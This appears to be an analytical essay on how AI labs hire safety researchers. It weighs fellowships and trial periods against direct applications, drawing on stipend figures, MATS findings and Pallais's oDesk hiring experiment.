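Fellows also keep their publications whether or not they join Anthropic. Over 65% of fellows publish, and a little over 35% join. If the two figures cover roughly the same people, around 45% of those who didn't join must have a publication, even if everyone who joined has one. Other employers can judge a fellow's published work directly, so they have less need to guess from Anthropic's decision. Fellows also leave with contacts at Anthropic and in the shared workspace.

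Participants can reject the employer, too, and a fixed term makes this easier. A fellow who leaves when the program ends doesn't have to explain why to the next interviewer, as someone who quit a permanent job after four months would. This helps most when people aren't sure they want to do research, such as an engineer who has never spent weeks on an experiment that might not work.

### How a lab could take on more of the risk

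A lab could pay severance to participants it doesn't hire. If Anthropic paid an extra month's stipend, about $16,700, to each fellow who left without joining, it would spend about $31,000 more per fellow hired, less than a tenth of the roughly $360,000 it already spends. The payment would cover about a month of the Denver parent's job search. Paying everyone who left, including those who turned down an offer, would avoid giving anyone a reason to hide an offer.

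An earlier hiring decision would be easier on fellows. If Anthropic told them after three months whether to expect an offer, those without one could look for work during the last month while still drawing the stipend. The wait would probably also be less stressful, and stress was a problem in Open Philanthropy's trial. The mentor would have one month less of evidence, but judging by the same trial, three months should usually be enough. Some fellows might stop working hard once they knew, so the lab might get less research from them.

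A lab with no vacancy for a good participant could say so in writing. Other employers would then have less reason to assume the participant had done poorly, as long as the lab didn't give the same letter to people it thought were weak.

The biggest change would be to hire people first and assess them afterwards, as OpenAI does with its early-career cohort. Those recruits can leave a previous job knowing that they have a permanent one. OpenAI can still dismiss them, since they are also at-will employees, but they keep their jobs unless it does. So far, though, OpenAI has mainly hired people with outstanding contest results this way.

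## How are candidates hired without a trial?

In July 2026, Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team opened a public hiring round for permanent jobs in all its research areas. Applicants didn't need to have worked with the team before. The process took them much less time than a fellowship would have, but it also gave the team much less information about them.

### A hiring round at Google DeepMind

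Applicants sent a CV and, ideally, a note with one paragraph on why they would fit and another on why they wanted to join. Farquhar and Shah asked for blunt language and real reasons, and warned against jargon. The team wants people who think AGI might come soon and could threaten human survival. An engineer who has spent ten years on databases may well think so, but their CV wouldn't show it. Farquhar and Shah therefore told people with no relevant experience that it was really important to explain why they wanted to change fields.

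Those who got through had a short screening interview, which the team designed so that lots of practice wouldn't help. It included no leetcode, the programming puzzles that many technology companies use and many candidates rehearse for months. A fairly small number then had about four remote interviews on a range of topics. In the engineering interviews they could use coding agents as much as they liked, and Farquhar and Shah expected that most people who didn't use them would fail. A very small number went on to interviews with particular teams. The process usually takes at least a couple of months.

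If each interview lasts about an hour, the team spends perhaps seven hours with someone it hires. Several interviewers presumably share those hours, so one person's taste matters less than it does when a mentor decides. Coding agents also make the interviews more like the job, since a candidate can build and test something substantial in an hour. But the team says it wants self-starters who are comfortable with uncertainty, and it can't observe much of either trait in an hour.

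### Permanent jobs at Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI's *Interview guide* describes a similar sequence for jobs across the company. After a résumé review and introductory calls, candidates take one or more skills tests, such as pair programming or a take-home project. They then have four to six hours of final interviews with four to six people. OpenAI says recruiters may ask for references after those interviews. A good reference at that stage can confirm a decision, but it comes too late to help an unknown applicant get an interview.

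Anthropic describes its process in less detail. On its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, it says it uses live coding tools for technical jobs and lets candidates look things up. It also asks about their experience and motivation. About half its technical staff had no machine learning experience before they joined, and it advises people with an engineering background to apply as engineers because they will do better in the interviews.

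Anthropic and Google DeepMind have taken opposite positions on whether candidates may use AI. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) bars candidates from using it in take-home tests or live interviews unless the company says otherwise. An engineer who relies on coding agents every day may therefore look better at Google DeepMind, while one who codes well alone may look better at Anthropic. Because the labs test somewhat different skills, a rejection from one is weaker evidence of a candidate's chances at the other than it might seem.

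The advertisements also differ in how much safety research experience they require. For its permanent alignment job, Anthropic wants significant engineering experience, some experience contributing to empirical AI research and some familiarity with technical safety work, with published papers a bonus. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), a job-board copy from June, lists the same requirements. For its fellowship, Anthropic treated research experience as a bonus too, so it could consider people who have the engineering skill but have never run an AI experiment.

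OpenAI's advertisements vary more. *Researcher, Alignment Science* requires hands-on experience of training, evaluating or debugging large models, and calls for people who don't need "close day-to-day handholding". But *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* requires no safety or alignment experience. For that job, OpenAI wants people who can take an ambiguous project from start to finish, and welcomes those who have only recently decided that safety matters. The job also pays more, at $380,000 to $500,000 compared with $250,000 to $445,000. So a good engineer with no safety record has at least one direct route into well-paid safety work.

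### Why it helps to be known

The hiring managers and other leaders MATS interviewed in late 2025 said the dominant hiring signal was having worked with a candidate or hearing a strong endorsement from a colleague they trusted. They learned far more from this than from credentials, interviews or even publications. They attributed this to the shortage of senior people to supervise new staff, since it is hard to tell from an interview how much supervision someone will need.

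The evidence that such references predict good work is weaker. In MATS's selection data, references from AI safety organizations were more strongly associated with selection than any other type. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* tested whether the same was true of mentors' later ratings of the fellows, but could do so for only one cohort. It found a modest link, which mostly disappeared after controlling for other facts about the applicants. Perhaps people with well-known referees also tend to have relevant research experience, which an employer can see directly. Range restriction may also hide part of the link, since MATS had used the references to choose these fellows.

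An applicant without a trial may thus be at a disadvantage partly because employers trust references too much. Their mistake would still hurt the applicant, because employers decide whom to hire.

For some jobs, however, a fellowship doesn't solve the problem. The people MATS interviewed distinguished research jobs at frontier companies from implementation jobs, which involve adding a safety method to a product without making the product worse at coding or following instructions. Labs rely heavily on their own engineers for implementation jobs because those engineers already know the company's systems. A former fellow who has only used open models doesn't know those systems, but one with rare expertise, such as in evaluating language models, may have a chance at a research job.

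One possible route is to join a lab as an ordinary engineer and move to safety later. There doesn't appear to be any data on how many people do this. Colleagues can watch the engineer work on the real codebase for years, and the engineer has a permanent salary during that time, but can't be sure that a safety team will have a vacancy.

### Do participants get the places first?

A lab with limited vacancies might fill them with people it already knows and consider strangers only for the rest. This matters most when the number of jobs is fixed, because every fellow hired leaves one fewer job for everyone else. MATS heard that some larger organizations had capacity for more staff but couldn't hire them because of internal headcount limits.

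The best evidence that this happens is Anthropic's 2025 statement that most of its recent Alignment Science hires came from its fellowship and similar programs. But that could also be true if Anthropic treated all candidates equally and the fellows were the best of them.

The evidence from OpenAI is weaker. Sale (2025), in *How to get (and ace) interviews at OpenAI!*, wrote that OpenAI's recruiters review the résumés of people referred by staff, while many other large technology companies leave referrals unread. Sale works for Rora, a firm that advises job candidates, and said some of its clients had also succeeded by writing to recruiters and hiring managers without an introduction. A referral may get a candidate's résumé read sooner, but it does not reserve them a place.

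OpenAI hires many safety researchers who did not go through its Residency. MATS publishes short biographies of 18 OpenAI staff who are provisionally listed as mentors for its fellows. Four mention a completed doctorate, and a fifth person is on leave from one. Four had worked at other technology companies, such as Google and Amazon, and two had worked on AI control at the UK AI Security Institute. None mentions the Residency. Some biographies are only a sentence long, so one or two of the 18 could be former residents, but it is unlikely that most of them came through a program that none of them mentions.

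No lab appears to publish the share of its safety hires who came through a trial, and calculating it requires the total number of safety hires as well as the number who came from trials. Anthropic had probably hired 50 to 70 fellows for safety work by the summer of 2026. They would make up between a third and a half of its safety hires if it hired 150 safety researchers over that period, but less than a fifth if it hired 400.

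### Might a lab ask for a trial instead?

A trial can also change what happens to applicants the lab isn't sure about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong hire is worth 100 to the lab, a weak hire costs it 100 and a trial costs 10. As in the earlier worked example, mentors approve 85% of strong participants and 15% of weak ones. The lab's expected gain then depends on how confident it is after the interviews:

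| Chance that the applicant is strong | Gain from hiring now | Gain from a trial first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −60 | −5 | Reject |
| 40% | −20 | 15 | Trial |
| 60% | 20 | 35 | Trial |
| 90% | 80 | 65 | Hire now |

Without a trial, the lab would hire anyone with more than a 50% chance of being strong. If it can offer trials, it should hire directly only those above 75% and offer a trial to anyone between 25% and 75%. This helps an applicant at 40%, who would otherwise be rejected, but an applicant at 60% faces four months of uncertainty instead of getting a job outright. That applicant might turn the trial down, particularly if a rival lab is willing to hire straight away, so a lab that insisted on trials would lose some good people.

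There is little evidence that labs move applicants for permanent jobs into trials. None of the advertisements for permanent jobs mentions the possibility of being offered a trial instead. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* notes that some MATS applicants were also considered for Anthropic's fellowship, so an application to one trial can lead to another, but these people hadn't applied for staff jobs. OpenAI's Agent Safety team is directly recruiting people with no safety experience, even though the company's Residency could test them first.

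Candidates may sort themselves before they apply. A physicist who reads both of Anthropic's advertisements will probably choose the fellowship, because the permanent job asks for AI research experience and the fellowship doesn't. Anthropic then never has to redirect them, and the effect wouldn't show up in statistics on rejected job applicants.

### What can replace a trial?

A research project with someone at the lab is the closest alternative to a trial. The lab's researcher learns much the same things about the collaborator as a mentor would, and can give the lab a calibrated reference. In its 2024 announcement of the fellowship, Anthropic marked nine papers as related to earlier projects between its mentors and outside researchers. One of them, *Many-shot jailbreaking*, is about getting a model to break its rules by filling a long prompt with examples of a model doing so. A collaborator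 has no guaranteed stipend, no fixed end date and no expectation that the lab will make a hiring decision.

Starting such a project as a stranger is also hard. Neel Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he gets more emails than he can answer, and advised people to write to a paper's first author rather than its well-known last author. Someone who joined a team in the last six months is more likely to have time. He is more interested in whether a person contributed a lot to a useful open-source library, or helped with a paper in a specific way, than in which lab they belong to. A good question about the research can also get his attention. But he tells people who ask him for mentorship that he mostly mentors through MATS.

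Labs can learn nearly as much about a candidate from an independent program like MATS as from their own fellowships, because the mentors often come from the labs. MATS scheduled its autumn 2026 cohort to last 10 weeks, a little over half the length of an Anthropic fellowship, with mentors from all three labs. It offered $5,000 a month, about 30% of Anthropic's stipend, plus housing and meals. The program welcomes technical people with no machine learning experience and considers remote participation in exceptional cases, so it might be an option for the software engineer in Bangalore, whom the labs' own programs mostly exclude. MATS said while recruiting for summer 2026 that it had supported 446 fellows, more than twice as many as Anthropic has had, so lab staff have been able to assess many people this way.

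A lab learns less from published papers, partly because they rarely show how much help the author had. Open-source work is often more revealing because the discussion of each change is usually public. A lab can see whether someone fixed a bug carefully, how they responded when another developer objected, and whether they kept maintaining the code afterwards. Tom Dupré la Tour, one of the OpenAI researchers on the MATS list, spent seven years as a core developer of scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library. A record like that shows more about how someone works on a shared codebase than a four-month trial could. Anthropic tells applicants to put independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source work at the top of their résumé.

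An engineer who has spent five years in industry working on a large production system has learned skills that most fellows never get to practice, and the lab can test some of them in an interview. But the engineer's work may be confidential, and unlike a fellowship, it provides little evidence of whether they can choose a good safety question. That ability matters much less for an implementation job.

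A reference can fill in some of what a paper or CV leaves out, provided the lab knows the referee's standards. One person MATS interviewed complained that "every professor says their students are brilliant." They suggested that every fellow leave with a structured evaluation from their mentor, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. This would help fellows who did well under a mentor the hiring lab doesn't know, but it could hurt those whose mentors rated them poorly.

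### What a first evaluation is worth

*Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (Pallais, 2014), a field experiment in another labor market, shows how much one evaluation can matter to someone without a record. It starts from the idea that hiring a newcomer reveals how good they are. If other employers can see that information, the worker gets most of the benefit through better jobs, while the first employer bears the cost. Firms therefore hire too few newcomers, much as Becker expected them to provide too little general training.

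Pallais ran the experiment on oDesk, an online marketplace where people around the world did short remote jobs. She advertised data-entry work, and 3,767 people applied at $3 an hour or less. She offered jobs to 952 of them, chosen at random, and kept the other 2,815 as a comparison group. The workers copied census records into a spreadsheet for up to 10 hours, and she then rated them publicly from one to five, based on measures such as speed, accuracy and whether they met the deadline.

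Half of the people Pallais chose could receive only a short, uninformative comment saying it had been a pleasure to work with them. The others got a detailed comment about their performance if they scored at least four. Pallais (2013), an earlier version of the paper, gives the results for the next two months, excluding the experimental job. The average earnings include people who earned nothing.

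| Workers | Found work | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| No experience, not hired by Pallais | 12% | $10 |
| No experience, hired, short comment | 30% | $27 |
| Experienced, not hired by Pallais | 55% | $121 |
| Experienced, hired, short comment | 53% | $101 |
| Experienced, hired, detailed comment possible | 69% | $187 |

One small job and a rating more than doubled the share of inexperienced workers who found other work, whether the rating came with a bland comment or a detailed one. Experienced workers benefited only from a detailed comment. Another rating with a bland comment made no significant difference for them, presumably because employers could already see several ratings.

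The workers averaged 7.6 hours on the job without any training, so they probably didn't learn much. The experiment therefore comes close to separating the value of being assessed from the value of being taught, which the labs' joining rates can't do. Pallais could also check whether being hired was enough on its own to help workers get more jobs, because other employers could see that a worker had been hired as soon as the job began but couldn't see the rating until 9 to 11 days later. The hired workers got no more jobs than the comparison group in the week when only the hiring was visible, but significantly more in the week after the ratings appeared.

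More information didn't help everyone. Among workers with a rating of four or five, a comment revealing that they had missed the deadline reduced their earnings by an average of $35 over two months, while one revealing that they had met it raised their earnings by $24. A standard mentor evaluation would presumably also help some fellows and hurt others, depending on what it revealed.

Data entry at $3 an hour is very different from safety research, so the size of these effects can't be used to estimate a fellow's chances at a lab. The more important difference is that oDesk showed its ratings to every employer, while a mentor's opinion reaches only those who ask for it. If Pallais's results apply to fellowships at all, a newcomer gains most from evidence that other employers can see, such as a paper, public code or a referee whom several labs know. Having "fellow" on a CV should help less,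 although employers can also see from a selective program's name that the person got in.

### Choosing between a trial and a direct application

Suppose a machine learning engineer has led two empirical safety papers and has a reference from a researcher the labs know. She already meets Anthropic's requirements for the permanent job. Over four months, a fellowship would pay her about $67,000, compared with a salary of at least $117,000, so she would lose about $50,000, and probably some equity, if Anthropic would have hired her anyway. The fellowship also would not guarantee her a job. She should apply directly to several labs at once. If she is bad at interviews, the fellowship is still a sensible second choice, because a mentor could see ability that her interviewers missed.

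A physicist who writes excellent simulation code but has never trained a model may be just as able, but without any AI research experience he probably wouldn't get an interview for Anthropic's permanent job. The fellowship is worth the uncertainty for him. If he can't get in, an independent program or a small published project would give employers their first evidence of his ability to do AI research.

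Applying directly too early could also set the physicist back a year, because Anthropic asks rejected candidates to wait 12 months before reapplying unless their experience or skills have materially changed. Anthropic doesn't give feedback on interviews, so the physicist might not find out what to improve. A completed fellowship would presumably count as a material change, but doing one before applying would be safer.

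The hardest case is probably a hedge fund engineer with a superb record that he can't show anyone. A lab might think he has a 60% chance of being strong. A trial is most useful to the lab at about that level of uncertainty, but he would have to give up a secure and very well-paid job to take one. He can at least prove his engineering skill in an interview, and OpenAI's Agent Safety team accepts a background in quantitative research. Applying there first would take a few days of preparation and interviews, and he could keep his job while he waited for an answer.
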